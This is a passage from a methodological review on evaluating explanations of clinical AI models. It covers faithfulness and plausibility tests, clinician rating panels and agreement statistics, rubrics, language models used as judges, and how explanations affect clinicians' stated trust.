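3. It truthfully reflects the model's decision process, which is the same requirement as faithfulness.
4. Its plausibility is informative, so that it looks reasonable when the prediction is right and unreasonable when the prediction is wrong.
5. The computer produces it fast enough for the task.

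The third guideline, faithfulness, takes priority over the fourth, plausibility, because a plausible but unfaithful explanation can mislead clinicians. Jin and colleagues test plausibility by measuring how much an explanation overlaps with clinicians' marks, but they advise against choosing an explanation method by this overlap.

They tested 16 methods on a network that graded brain tumours from MRI scans, and 12 of them on a network that detected tears in the meniscus, a piece of knee cartilage. In removal tests, five methods did much better than random on the tumour task, but none clearly did on the knee task. Guided Backpropagation was among the best on tumours even though it had failed Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation test, so a single test is not enough to approve a method.

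The plausibility score is the share of the heatmap's total brightness that falls inside the marked region. It is calculated for each type of MRI scan, with more weight given to the types that mattered most to the model. The score correlated at 0.59 with neurosurgeons' ratings of the heatmaps, so it accounts for about a third of the variation in those ratings.

They then compared the scores for right and wrong predictions. On the tumour task, the method with the clearest difference had a median of 0.55 for right predictions and 0.24 for wrong ones, but the two ranges overlapped widely. Guided Backpropagation scored 0.78 for right predictions and 0.76 for wrong ones. On the knee task, no method scored significantly higher for right predictions. A doctor who trusted predictions with plausible heatmaps would therefore have accepted many of the wrong ones.

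The researchers concluded that none of the 16 methods was ready for clinical use. The evidence on plausibility is weaker than the evidence on truthfulness. Only about one in ten tumour predictions was wrong, so the medians for wrong predictions are imprecise. The knee marks were boxes around the whole meniscus, so a heatmap could score well without locating the tear. Later work has not produced an agreed test, and *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence* (Fayaz, Hagsong and colleagues, 2026) still lists the lack of standard evaluation frameworks among the field's main problems.

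### Cancer reports without the experts' evidence

Expert marks can also be a poor guide to what a model needs. Metzner and colleagues had 99,125 passages from cancer pathology reports that specialists had marked as evidence of where the tumour began. They trained the same two networks on three versions of the data and tested them on complete reports.

| Training text | Accuracy of the simpler network | Accuracy of the other network |
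|---|---|---|
| Marked passages only | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Reports without the marked passages | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Complete reports | 0.89 | 0.90 |

Removing the experts' evidence from the training reports hardly reduced accuracy. The marked passages made up only about 4% of the text, and the rest of a report may well repeat the diagnosis in other words. The networks may also have learned from details that no specialist would cite. Networks trained only on the marked passages were less accurate, but they were tested on full-length reports, which their training had not included, so this does not prove that the passages lacked essential information.

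The researchers also measured how many of the marked words were among those that received the most attention from one of the networks. Adding the marked passages to the training reports increased this overlap, but adding a similar number of new reports increased it nearly as much on one of the two measures. New reports also improved accuracy more (0.903 against 0.888 for the simpler network). Metzner and colleagues therefore recommend that anyone who mainly wants accuracy should pay experts to label more reports rather than mark evidence.

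The specialists marked these passages while checking a diagnosis that a model had already suggested. They did not see the model's reasons, but the suggestion could have influenced which words they looked for. A hospital that collects marks during routine quality control will have the same problem.

### Whose marks, and which ones

The people who mark the evidence determine what counts as a good rationale. MDACE's coders followed billing rules, which exclude nursing notes as evidence for a diagnosis code, so a model that correctly identified a pressure sore from a nurse's description would score lower for citing it. Both annotators of Li and colleagues' dataset had medical degrees, but one marked all 150 summaries and the other checked only part of 13. The evidence marked for long-term use of anticoagulants includes aspirin and Plavix, which are antiplatelet drugs with their own codes, so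 a rationale that rightly left them out would have lower recall.

Experts can also disagree about what counts as evidence. Beckh and colleagues found some cases where a model had highlighted a drug along with the disease, such as acyclovir for shingles. A drug the patient was already taking on arrival is a clue to the diagnosis, but one prescribed after the diagnosis is not, even though a model can still use it to predict the code. The marking instructions need to cover such cases, or annotators will mark them inconsistently.

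Several sets of evidence may be valid even when everyone follows the instructions. If one team marks enough evidence to support a code and another marks all of it, the second team's marks should include the first's. Beckh and colleagues checked 331 codes that both of MDACE's teams had assigned and found this for only 55, though they may not have counted codes where the two sets were identical.

In the invented case, a second physician might mark only lactate and arterial pressure, because together they are enough to suggest shock. Rationales A and B each include both of these inputs and one other, so both would now have an F1 of 0.80. B loses its advantage only because the marks changed. The evaluator should therefore keep each clinician's marks separate and score every rationale against each set. Scoring the clinicians' marks against one another shows how much overlap to expect. If no clinicians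 are available to mark records, the inputs of an established severity score can replace their marks, but they are also only one of the possible valid sets.

A harder problem is that a model may use a real signal that clinicians don't know about. Suppose the network learns that patients whose blood pressure varies unusually little from hour to hour are more likely to die, and that this holds in other hospitals. Clinicians would not have marked this signal, so a faithful rationale that included it would lose precision, just as rationale A does for including the weekend. Jin and colleagues argue for this reason that clinicians' marks are not the correct answer for an explanation. A faithful explanation that contradicts the marks may reveal a flaw in the model or a new medical finding.

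Overlap is therefore most useful after a rationale has passed the removal tests. The evaluator can then ask the clinicians about each input in the rationale that they did not mark. For rationale A, the only such input is weekend admission. A physician who knows that the hospital performs planned surgery only on weekdays could quickly explain it.

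## Running a panel of clinicians to rate rationales

Overlap scores suit highlighted words and measurements, but not written arguments, which can give a clinician's own reason in different words. For these, the evaluator can show finished rationales to a panel of clinicians and ask for their opinion, including whether the reasons support the prediction and would help someone decide what to do next.

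### Choosing raters and cases

The raters should be clinicians who would use the model and did not help build it. At least two of them should rate each rationale, because a low score from only one rater could mean that the rationale is weak or that the rater is strict.

Rating more cases makes the result more precise. If clinicians accept half of 30 rationales, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 32% to 68%. With 100 rationales, it runs from roughly 40% to 60%. Showing four rationales for each of 30 patients produces 120 ratings per clinician, but those ratings still cover only 30 patients.

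The sample also needs enough wrong predictions. Suppose the intensive-care unit's model labels 80% of patients correctly. A random sample of 30 would contain only about six wrong labels, so the evaluator draws 25 patients with right labels and 25 with wrong ones. The panel accepts the rationales for 20 of the right labels (80%) and 18 of the wrong ones (72%). Weighted by the model's usual mix of right and wrong labels, the acceptance rate is 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.72 = 0.78. This overall rate is high, but the clinicians accepted rationales for wrong labels almost as often as for right ones, so a sound-looking rationale hardly helps them tell which labels are right. The evaluator can also swap a few rationales between patients as a control. If the panel accepts those too, the evaluator can learn little from its other ratings.

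*Rationalizing Medical Relation Prediction from Corpus-level Statistics* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2020), an early study, had none of these safeguards. Its model uses how often terms appear together in patients' records to predict how two medical terms are related, such as whether a drug may treat a disease. The model's rationales are other pairs of terms. For example, it predicted that cephalosporins may treat bacterial infection partly because cefuroxime, a cephalosporin, may treat infectious diseases.

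For each of 30 predictions, one physician scored the top five rationales from 0 to 3 by how much each helped them trust the prediction. The five scores totaled 6.14 out of 15 on average, compared with 2.24 for rationales taken only from an existing medical database. The physician ranked the new rationales higher in 17 cases and the database rationales higher in 5, with 8 ties.

All 30 predictions were correct, so we can't tell from the scores whether the rationales would have made a wrong prediction just as convincing. They might have, because some rationales for correct predictions were nonsense, such as "overbite may treat perennial allergic rhinitis". The researchers had also explained their method beforehand to the physician, who had endorsed it as one way to gain trust. Wang and colleagues conclude that their rationales help to earn experts' trust, but their evidence is one physician's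 preference between two sets of rationales.

### Hiding the method and the outcome

Raters who know which method produced a rationale may favour the newer one, so the evaluator should remove the names and randomise the order. Raters may still recognise a method from its format. A fluent paragraph will also look better than a list of numbers, regardless of which more accurately describes how the model works. To compare attribution methods, the evaluator should present all the rationales in the same format and at similar length.

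Raters should not know whether the prediction was right either. A physician who knows that the patient died will probably find the rationale for a high-risk prediction more convincing, and a clinician at the bedside won't have that knowledge. The physicians who checked GPT-4V's rationales already knew the official answers. Knowing the answer makes some errors easier to spot, so the evaluator can run two rounds. The clinicians first rate the rationale without knowing the outcome and lock their scores, then learn the outcome and look for errors they missed.

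### Scores, comparisons and questions

The panel can score each rationale on a scale or choose the better of two. Choosing cancels out differences in how strict the raters are and can detect small differences in quality, but it does not show whether either rationale is good. In seven of the eight ties in the study by Wang and colleagues, the physician found both sets equally unhelpful. Scores on a scale would show this, but they tend to cluster near the top.

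Either way, the evaluator should ask separate questions:

1. Are the stated reasons medically correct, and do they support this prediction?
2. Would they help you decide what to do next?
3. Do they help you trust the prediction?

The answers can differ for the same rationale. The Saturday patient's weekend rationale, for example, is medically unsound and should lower trust, but it is useful as a warning. A single quality rating would hide these differences. The third question measures stated trust, for which researchers have also developed full questionnaires.

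In *TRIAGE*, Jang, Chu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to read intensive-care records, write one argument for survival and another for death, and then give a risk. Two clinicians rated four rationales for each of 30 patients, scoring each rationale from 1 to 5 on separate questions.

| Source of the rationale | Consistency | Correctness | Helpfulness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
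| TRIAGE, arguing for both outcomes | 4.55 | 4.35 | 4.55 | 4.48 |
| TRIAGE, arguing for one outcome | 4.43 | 4.32 | 3.93 | 4.23 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4.72 | 4.60 | 4.73 | 4.68 |
| Integrated Gradients, as text | 3.28 | 3.43 | 2.48 | 3.07 |

Arguing for both outcomes made the rationales more helpful but hardly changed their correctness. Jang and colleagues suggest that clinicians want to see the evidence both for and against a prediction.

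GPT-5.1 received the highest ratings but predicted less well than TRIAGE, with an AUROC of 0.839 against 0.873. A hospital that chose between them by panel ratings would have picked the worse predictor. The sample contained 20 survivors and 10 patients who died, but the researchers don't give separate ratings for right and wrong predictions. The average rating of about 4.5 therefore doesn't show whether the clinicians would have noticed a wrong prediction.

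### Correcting agreement for chance

Before relying on a panel's average, the evaluator should check whether its members agree. Suppose two clinicians each accept or reject 50 rationales.

| | Second clinician accepts | Second clinician rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First clinician accepts | 44 | 3 | 47 |
| First clinician rejects | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 46 | 4 | 50 |

They agree on 45 of 50, or 90%. But two people who accept nearly everything will agree most of the time even if they never read the rationales. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

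kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The first clinician accepts 94% of the rationales and the second accepts 92%. By chance, both would accept 0.94 × 0.92 = 0.865 of them and both would reject 0.06 × 0.08 = 0.005, so expected agreement is 0.87. Observed agreement is 0.90, which gives a kappa of (0.90 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87) = 0.23. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is agreement no better than chance.

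The low kappa doesn't prove that the clinicians judge badly. They both rejected only one rationale and split on five others, which is too few to show whether they can recognise a bad one. If the sample had contained more bad rationales, so that they both accepted 23, both rejected 22 and split on the same five, agreement would still be 90% but kappa would be 0.80. This is another reason to include wrong predictions and swapped rationales. The evaluator should publish the whole table, because neither the 90% nor the 0.23 is enough to interpret the result.

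For scores on a scale, the usual measure is the intraclass correlation:

intraclass correlation = variance between rationales / (variance between rationales + variance between raters + leftover variance)

Suppose one clinician rates three rationales 3, 4 and 5, and another rates them 2, 3 and 4. They rank the rationales identically, but the second clinician is one point stricter. The variance between rationales is 1, the variance between raters is 0.5 and the residual variance is 0, so the intraclass correlation is 1/(1 + 0.5) = 0.67. Some versions ignore differences in strictness and would give 1, so evaluators have to say which version they used.

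The two clinicians' ratings in the TRIAGE study had an intraclass correlation of 0.61 for helpfulness, 0.35 for consistency and 0.11 for correctness. This version of the coefficient counts it as disagreement when one rater is stricter than the other, and one clinician averaged 3.72 while the other averaged 4.51. Jang and colleagues attribute the 0.11 partly to a ceiling effect, since one clinician gave 87.5% of the rationales the top score. When almost every score is a 5, the variance between rationales is close to zero, and so is the correlation. Gwet's AC2, an agreement coefficient that is less affected by such lopsided ratings, was 0.59.

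The average correctness of 4.35 is therefore weak evidence that the rationales were correct. The evidence on helpfulness is stronger because both clinicians rated arguments for both outcomes as more helpful, by 0.93 and 0.30 points, although the smaller difference could be due to chance. GPT-5.1's lead came from only one clinician's ratings.

### A clear majority with almost no agreement

With more than two raters, the evaluator can use Fleiss' kappa, which is based on the share of rater pairs that agree on each case. Four raters form six pairs, so if three prefer the first explanation and one calls a tie, three of the six pairs agree. Fleiss' kappa averages these shares over all cases and corrects for chance as before. The expected agreement is calculated by squaring each answer's share of all ratings and adding the squares.

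*Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports it for a panel of four specialists with at least ten years' experience. Its method, TI-SAE, trains a second network to break a prediction model's internal signals into recurring patterns, each involving a few measurements during particular hours of a patient's stay. A language model then labels the patterns. For example, it labels one involving urea, creatinine and urine output "Acute Kidney Injury with Oliguria".

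For 50 patients, another step turned the output of TI-SAE and of Integrated Gradients into short explanations of the predicted risk of death. The clinicians compared each pair without knowing which method each explanation came from. They first chose which explanation better identified clinical concepts and which was more useful for deciding on next steps. After locking those answers, they saw each method's output and chose the explanation that was more faithful to the output it came from.

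| | Majority preferred TI-SAE | Majority preferred Integrated Gradients | Tie | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical concepts | 39 | 4 | 7 | 0.04 |
| Usefulness for next steps | 23 | 9 | 18 | 0.18 |
| Faithfulness to the source | 4 | 4 | 42 | −0.06 |

On clinical concepts, 134 of the clinicians' 200 answers favoured TI-SAE, 40 favoured Integrated Gradients and 26 were ties, but the clinicians agreed on individual patients hardly more than chance would predict. With those proportions, the agreement expected by chance is 0.67² + 0.20² + 0.13² = 0.51. A kappa of 0.04 means that pairs of clinicians actually agreed about 53% of the time.

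Both results can be true because all four clinicians preferred TI-SAE for most patients, but not for the same patients. The panel supports the claim that clinicians prefer TI-SAE's explanations on average, but its votes cannot identify the patients for whom those explanations are better. The evidence for an average preference is weaker on usefulness, where one of the four clinicians split 22 to 22.

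Yeo and colleagues attribute the low agreement to borderline cases and to differences in how often clinicians called ties. On faithfulness, one clinician called 45 ties and another called none. Yeo and colleagues also report that when two clinicians both chose a side on clinical concepts, they chose the same one 68% of the time. But chance would produce roughly 64%, since all four clinicians mostly chose TI-SAE, so ties do not explain much of the disagreement. Clearer rules for calling a tie and a practice round on other patients might have improved agreement.

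The clinicians' preference may also have depended more on the wording of the explanations than on the attribution method. When the researchers removed TI-SAE's labels from the explanations, a language model judging the same comparison favoured TI-SAE by only 24 to 23. When a language model first summarised the output of Integrated Gradients, the judge favoured Integrated Gradients by 39 to 11. The clinicians did not repeat these comparisons.

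### Why raters cannot see faithfulness

Suppose two networks both give the Saturday patient a risk of 0.80, one because of her lactate and the other because she arrived on a weekend. Both display the rationale "because of lactate and mean arterial pressure". A physician would have to give both rationales the same rating because everything she sees is identical, even though only the first network's rationale is faithful. More experience or a better questionnaire would not help, because the difference is inside the networks.

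To rate faithfulness, the clinicians compared each explanation with the output of the method behind it. This tests only whether the language model summarised that output accurately. If the output misrepresents the network, an accurate summary repeats the error.

Measuring a rationale's faithfulness to the network requires removal tests, which Yeo and colleagues ran on five networks. They also tried replacing clinical raters with a check based on SOFA, a severity score that grades failure in each of six organ systems from 0 to 4. The check measures how often a method gives more weight to a measurement that indicates organ failure than to one that doesn't, expressed as an AUROC. Each cell below gives TI-SAE's score, then the best score from any other method, both averaged over three prediction tasks and two datasets. The middle columns give the area over the perturbation curve.

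| Network | Removal test, nearest recorded value | Removal test, median | Severity check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.086, 0.063 | 0.092, 0.100 | 0.593, 0.578 |
| Pretrained transformer | 0.076, 0.054 | 0.071, 0.086 | 0.589, 0.611 |
| HyMaTE | 0.097, 0.062 | 0.099, 0.098 | 0.614, 0.625 |
| BAT | 0.043, 0.037 | 0.038, 0.071 | 0.588, 0.608 |
| STraTS | 0.016, 0.071 | 0.015, 0.106 | 0.536, 0.621 |

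TI-SAE was the most faithful method on four networks when each removed measurement was replaced with the patient's nearest recorded value. When the median was used instead, it led on only one network, by 0.001. The researchers prefer the nearest value because it creates more realistic patients, but the claim that TI-SAE is more faithful depends on that choice.

No method did well on the severity check, where random attributions score 0.50. Yeo and colleagues call passing it necessary but not sufficient for clinical plausibility. A faithful attribution can fail the check, because one that correctly highlighted weekend admission would get no credit. For predicting long stays in one dataset, TI-SAE scored 0.312 on the first network, so it mostly ranked normal measurements above abnormal ones. That ranking could accurately reflect the network's reasoning if the network predicts a short stay from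 signs of recovery.

### Rubrics for written reasoning

Asking whether a long argument is "sound" leaves each clinician to decide what to look for. A rubric breaks the question into parts and describes what earns each score. Jiang and colleagues reviewed the rubrics available for clinical reasoning, and three of these illustrate different approaches.

R-IDEA comes from medical education, where teachers use it to score the reasoning in doctors' admission notes. It has four parts: the case summary, the list of possible diagnoses, the explanation of the leading diagnosis and the discussion of alternatives. The original version, IDEA, had intraclass correlations between 0.53 and 0.64. R-IDEA reached 0.84 in one study, but nobody has established that it is as reliable for text from language models.

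MedR-Bench compares a model's reasoning with reference reasoning taken from published case reports, for 957 diagnosis cases and 496 treatment cases. It showed that a model can omit critical steps even when most of the steps it gives are accurate. MedThink-Bench has 500 medical questions for which experts wrote out the reasoning, and a language model checks how many of the experts' points appear in an answer. Scoring against a reference is more uniform, but it could penalize a clinician who reached the same diagnosis through different but valid reasoning.

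Jiang and colleagues found that no rubric covers how a model should handle a record that changes over time. A doctor may suspect sepsis in Monday's note and rule it out in Wednesday's, and none of the rubrics tests whether the model treats the later note as replacing the earlier one. There are tests of whether a model preserves a doctor's uncertainty, or changes its diagnosis when a decisive fact changes, but only for narrower tasks. No rubric can measure faithfulness either, because a rubric scores only the text.

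Simple checklists also count every item equally, so a treatment plan that satisfies nine of ten items scores 90% even if it fails the tenth by including a drug the patient must not take. In one study that the review cites, models satisfied 80% to 90% of simple, low-stakes items but only 32% to 42% of those essential for safety.

The same researchers have since drafted a rubric that addresses this (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026, *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Model*). It flags safety-critical errors separately, so good scores elsewhere cannot offset them. Clinicians write down the required findings, acceptable alternatives and dangerous errors for each case before anyone sees a model's response. Raters record "indeterminate" when they cannot judge an item, and "not applicable" only when the task does not call for it. If the rules change after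 raters have seen responses, the evaluator keeps the old ratings, rescores everything and tests agreement on new material. The researchers have not yet tested the rubric's reliability, but an evaluator could adopt these precautions with any rubric.

### When a language model can replace raters

Clinicians are expensive, so researchers increasingly use language models to do the rating. Jang and colleagues used GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to score rationales for 1,000 patients with a rubric adapted from IDEA. For the 30 patients whose rationales the clinicians had rated, they checked whether the models and the clinicians rated the same rationale higher, TRIAGE's or the one from Integrated Gradients. The models and the clinicians agreed in all 30 cases on consistency and helpfulness, and in 28 on correctness.

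That test was too easy. The language models chose TRIAGE for all 1,000 patients, so a judge that always answered "TRIAGE" would have done just as well. Comparing the two versions of TRIAGE, or TRIAGE with GPT-5.1, would have been harder. For this dataset, TRIAGE had also learned from rationales that GPT-5.1 wrote, so GPT-5.1 may have favoured a style like its own.

Yeo and colleagues avoided that problem by having GPT-4o judge explanations written by Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-4o's totals for clinical concepts (33 to 15) and usefulness (32 to 18) favored the same side as the clinicians' majorities. But on individual patients, its agreement with the clinicians was no better than chance, with an average kappa of −0.03 for concepts, −0.01 for usefulness and 0.08 for faithfulness.

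High published agreement can also be misleading. Jiang and colleagues cite an audit of 21 language models used as judges, in which raw agreement exceeded kappa by 33 to 41 percentage points. Some judges gave the same answer every time a pair was repeated but were strongly biased by which explanation came first. MedThink-Bench's judge has a correlation of 0.68 to 0.87 with experts, but correlation doesn't measure whether the scores match. A judge that scored every rationale one point higher than the experts did would correlate perfectly with them.

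An evaluator who wants to use a language model as a judge can check it as follows:

1. Choose a model from a different developer than the one that wrote the rationales.
2. Have at least two clinicians rate a sample that includes wrong predictions and rationales with planted errors.
3. Have the model rate the same sample, and for paired comparisons repeat it with the order reversed.
4. Calculate kappa between the model and each clinician, and between the clinicians.
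5. Repeat the check when the type of rationale or the judging model changes.

The language model can rate the remaining cases if the clinicians' agreement with each other is well above chance and the model agrees with them about as well as they agree with each other. On clinical concepts, GPT-4o would have met the second condition but not the first, because the clinicians' kappa was only 0.04. When clinicians disagree that much, the evaluator needs to improve the questions or the rubric before using a language model.

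## Measuring stated trust and what raises it

A panel's ratings show whether clinicians find a rationale sound, but not whether it raises their trust in the model. Intensive-care physicians who see "0.80, because of lactate and mean arterial pressure" might rate their trust at 7 out of 10, but they might have given 0.80 alone a 7 as well. The evaluator therefore has to collect trust ratings both with and without the rationale, using a question that measures trust well enough to detect a difference.

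### Single ratings and longer scales

The quickest way to measure trust is to ask clinicians a single question after each case. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) asked clinicians to rate their trust in an AI's diagnosis from 1 (no trust) to 10 (complete trust). Clinicians can answer in seconds, so the evaluator can ask about every patient. But a low rating doesn't show whether the clinician doubts the model's competence or can't follow its reasons.

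Longer scales ask for agreement with several statements. In 2000, Jian, Bisantz and Drury published a scale for trust in automation, and Madsen and Gregor published one for trust between people and computers. Madsen and Gregor distinguish cognition-based trust from affect-based trust. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) describes the first as a rational judgement of a system's clarity and technical ability, and the second as a product of feelings and past experience. A later scale by Hoffman and colleagues measures satisfaction with an explanation.

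| Scale | What it covers | Sample statements, in paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Jian and colleagues | Trust and distrust in a system | The system is reliable. I am wary of the system. |
| Madsen and Gregor, cognition-based | Understanding, competence and reliability | I understand how the system will help me decide. |
| Madsen and Gregor, affect-based | Faith and attachment | I would feel a loss if I could no longer use the system. |
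| Hoffman and colleagues | Satisfaction with an explanation | The explanation has enough detail. It helps me judge when to trust the system. |

Satisfaction with an explanation can rise while trust falls. A physician might be fully satisfied with the explanation "because of weekend admission", since it makes clear how the model reached 0.80, and trust that prediction less because of it.

Negative statements help to catch careless answers. On a scale from 1 to 7, the evaluator subtracts each answer to a negative statement from 8 before averaging. A physician who ticks 6 for every statement, including "I am wary of the system", then scores 6 on the positive statements and 2 on the negative ones, so she probably didn't read the statements.

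To check that the statements belong together, evaluators usually calculate Cronbach's alpha, where k is the number of statements:

alpha = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the statements' variances / variance of the total score)

Suppose three statements each have a variance of 1. If clinicians' answers to them are unrelated, the total score has a variance of 3 and alpha is 0. If clinicians who agree with one statement tend to agree with the others, the total might have a variance of 7, which gives an alpha of 1.5 × (1 − 3/7) = 0.86. A high alpha shows only that the statements measure something in common, which could be how much clinicians like the interface. A stricter test, from Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, is to make the model worse and see whether the scores fall.

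There is little evidence that these scales work as intended with clinicians. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues reviewed 51 studies in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026). The study they consider most rigorous used a trust-in-automation scale and the explanation satisfaction scale, but its 118 participants were not experts. In another study, 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they understood a model's explanations, so clinicians may report being satisfied with explanations they have misunderstood.

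Long scales are also tiring to repeat. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* had 59 nurses and 9 physicians answer three trust items for each of 21 written cases. Each participant gave 63 answers, whereas Jian and colleagues' twelve-statement scale would have required 252. A reasonable compromise is to ask one to three questions after each case and give the full scale once at the end.

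The evaluator also has to say which kind of trust a score measures. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) ranks both "cognitive trust" in a system's reasoning and "behavioural trust", which means relying on its final decision. An average of the two would be hard to interpret because it would mix trust with reliance.

### Two reviews and their counts

Rosenbacke and colleagues searched for studies published up to March 2023 that measured how explanations affect clinicians' trust in AI. Only ten of 778 articles qualified. Five reported higher trust, three found no effect, and two found that trust could rise or fall depending on the explanation.

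| Subject of the study | Clinicians | Measure of trust | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI use at three hospitals in Taiwan | 295 | Survey, 5 points | Higher |
| UK radiographers' views of AI | 86 | Survey, 10 points | Higher |
| Pathology images | 31 | Survey, 7 points, and interviews | Higher |
| Brain tumour images | 10 | Survey, 5 points | Higher |
| Antibiotic resistance | Not stated | Clinicians' own reports | Higher |
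| X-rays | 223 | Rating, 7 points | No effect |
| Knee images | 13 | Confidence rating, 6 points | No effect |
| Breast cancer prediction | 2 | Score from impression and confidence | No effect |
| Chemotherapy prescribing | 41 | Rating, 5 points, and interviews | Mixed |
| Cancer prescribing | 24 | Interviews | Mixed |

A count like this gives the two physicians in the breast cancer study as much weight as the 295 physicians in Taiwan. The breast cancer study mainly developed a way to calculate trust. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe one of the ten studies, apparently this one, as reaching no conclusion.

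Counting the positive results also overstates the evidence, because they come from weak designs. The Taiwanese survey found that physicians who perceived AI's results as more explainable were more inclined to trust it, but this is a correlation between two opinions. The pathology study asked participants whether the explanations had increased their trust. About 70% agreed and 10% disagreed, but people are poor judges of how they would have answered without an explanation. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* (Hekler and Buettner, 2026) cites the 70% more broadly, as a finding about physicians in general.

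By contrast, the 223 physicians in the X-ray study saw images with and without annotations, and the annotations had little or no effect on their trust. Physicians without specialist training in radiology diagnosed more accurately with annotations (p = 0.042), a benefit that measuring trust alone would have missed. Their confidence in their diagnoses did not change significantly.

Ud Din and colleagues' count is more favourable. In the 33 studies that used a dedicated measure of trust, the effect was positive in 24, mixed in 7, absent in 1 and negative in 1. Chance alone could not produce 24 positive results if each required a statistically significant rise in trust, but many of the studies were not set up to measure a rise. About 20 of the 51 studies in the review had no comparison group, so a "positive" result from one of them may mean only that clinicians gave a heatmap a high rating.

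The median study had ten clinicians. If their individual changes in trust have a standard deviation of 2 points on a ten-point scale, the 95% confidence interval for the average change extends about 1.4 points in either direction. A study of that size will miss most real effects and will probably exaggerate any it does detect. Ud Din and colleagues rated about 60% of the studies at high risk of bias, partly because they automatically gave that rating to any study with fewer than ten clinicians.

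The eight studies with a low risk of bias give less support to the count. In one, 97 clinicians surveyed reported high trust in heatmap explanations, but the study had no comparison. The study with 118 participants found that counterfactual explanations, which show what change in the input would change the prediction, earned more trust than two kinds of heatmap. Every group saw explanations, so the study cannot show whether explanations raise trust. In another, 28 clinicians saw increasingly detailed explanations of breast cancer predictions, with no significant effect on trust.

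The two reviews therefore show that explanations can raise stated trust, but not how often or by how much. They are more useful for showing how explanations differ.

### Short and clinically relevant reasons

Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that explanations raised trust mainly when they were clear, concise and relevant to practice. The strongest evidence for brevity concerns whether clinicians read and understand an explanation. In the two prescribing studies, physicians and pharmacists skipped explanations that were long, repetitive or slow to use. In the breast cancer study with 28 clinicians, added detail made the explanations harder to understand but did not change trust.

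A short explanation can omit the model's limitations and make a prediction seem more certain than it is. The explanation "Because of lactate and mean arterial pressure" is clear and concise, but it leaves out the weekend admission.

In *What Clinicians Want*, Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019) interviewed six intensive-care and four emergency clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto to find out what clinicians consider relevant. The intensive-care clinicians imagined an alarm for imminent cardiac arrest in a patient they had not been worried about. The emergency clinicians imagined a patient who looked well but had a high-risk score. Both groups wanted to compare the inputs behind the result with their own assessment and expected the model to rely on features that current medical evidence supports.

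Relevance depends on what the clinician already knows. Tonekaboni and colleagues point out that highlighting a patient's age doesn't help if clinicians would respond the same way at any age. In the invented additive model, age added 0.08 to the Saturday patient's risk, more than lactate and arterial pressure combined. A developer who removed age from the rationale to make it more relevant would also make it less faithful.

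Clinicians' trust can depend on the type of explanation they see. In one study of prostate scans that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed, ten radiologists trusted the model less after seeing heatmaps, because the maps highlighted the wrong places. In another prostate study, seven radiologists used interactive explanations that referred to clinical concepts, and the results for trust were positive. This comparison is only suggestive, because the studies had different designs and very few participants. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026) describes an experiment in which 63 surgeons and physicians gave clinician-friendly formats higher trust scores than raw SHAP charts.

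Familiar formats may help for the same reason. Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, interviewed psychologists at a Danish online clinic while they used a model on invented patient records. The model estimated which of four treatments, such as those for depression or panic disorder, suited each patient. The psychologists found its reasons easier to interpret when it presented questionnaire answers in a form similar to the total scores they already used. They also valued seeing evidence both for and against a prediction, like the clinicians who rated TRIAGE's two-sided arguments.

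Developers may not anticipate these preferences. Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians wanted to know how to use a result in their existing work, while the AI experts focused on technical characteristics and performance scores. A development team that tests its rationales only on colleagues could choose ones that clinicians find unhelpful.

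### Reasons to act on, and stated limits

The clinicians Tonekaboni and colleagues interviewed found an explanation useful mainly when it affected what they did next, for example by prompting them to check on the patient, order another laboratory test or choose a treatment. For the Saturday patient, "low urine output" is more useful than "74 years old" because only the former suggests things to check.

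Which explanations clinicians find actionable depends on how much time they have. Tonekaboni and colleagues report that intensive-care clinicians, who may have only minutes to respond, would find counterfactuals and comparisons with similar patients a distraction. Clinicians in the chemotherapy study found those two types easier to understand than the alternatives. The audience may matter too. According to *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a news report on a study of clinical scenarios, physicians and people standing in for patients both valued causal explanations, but the patient group was more satisfied with counterfactual ones.

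There is less evidence that actionable reasons raise trust. Of the 22 studies in Ud Din and colleagues' review that explicitly measured usefulness for clinical decisions, 20 reported positive results, but a clinician can find a rationale useful without trusting the model more. The clinicians interviewed described what they wanted from a system they had not yet used, and most of those in Toronto already knew about medical AI.

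Clinicians also say they trust a model more when they know its limits. Those in Toronto could accept a less accurate model if they knew why it fell short, for instance because it lacked part of the patient's history. They regarded a certainty score as a kind of explanation, and some suggested hiding predictions below a threshold score to reduce alarms. The Danish psychologists also welcomed charts showing the model's uncertainty, because they expected some cases to be ambiguous. Even so, they would trust the model only for low-risk tasks, such as screening patients before an interview, and only with safeguards, such as a flag for suicide risk.

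Interviews like these cannot show whether clinicians adjust their trust from one prediction to the next. Chanda and colleagues tested this by telling clinicians whether the AI had found "strong" or "some" evidence for its diagnosis. Average trust ratings were almost the same, at 6.95 for confident predictions and 6.96 for uncertain ones. The clinicians may not have noticed the difference in wording, or may have cared more about the diagnosis itself.

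### Explanations compared with validation and familiarity

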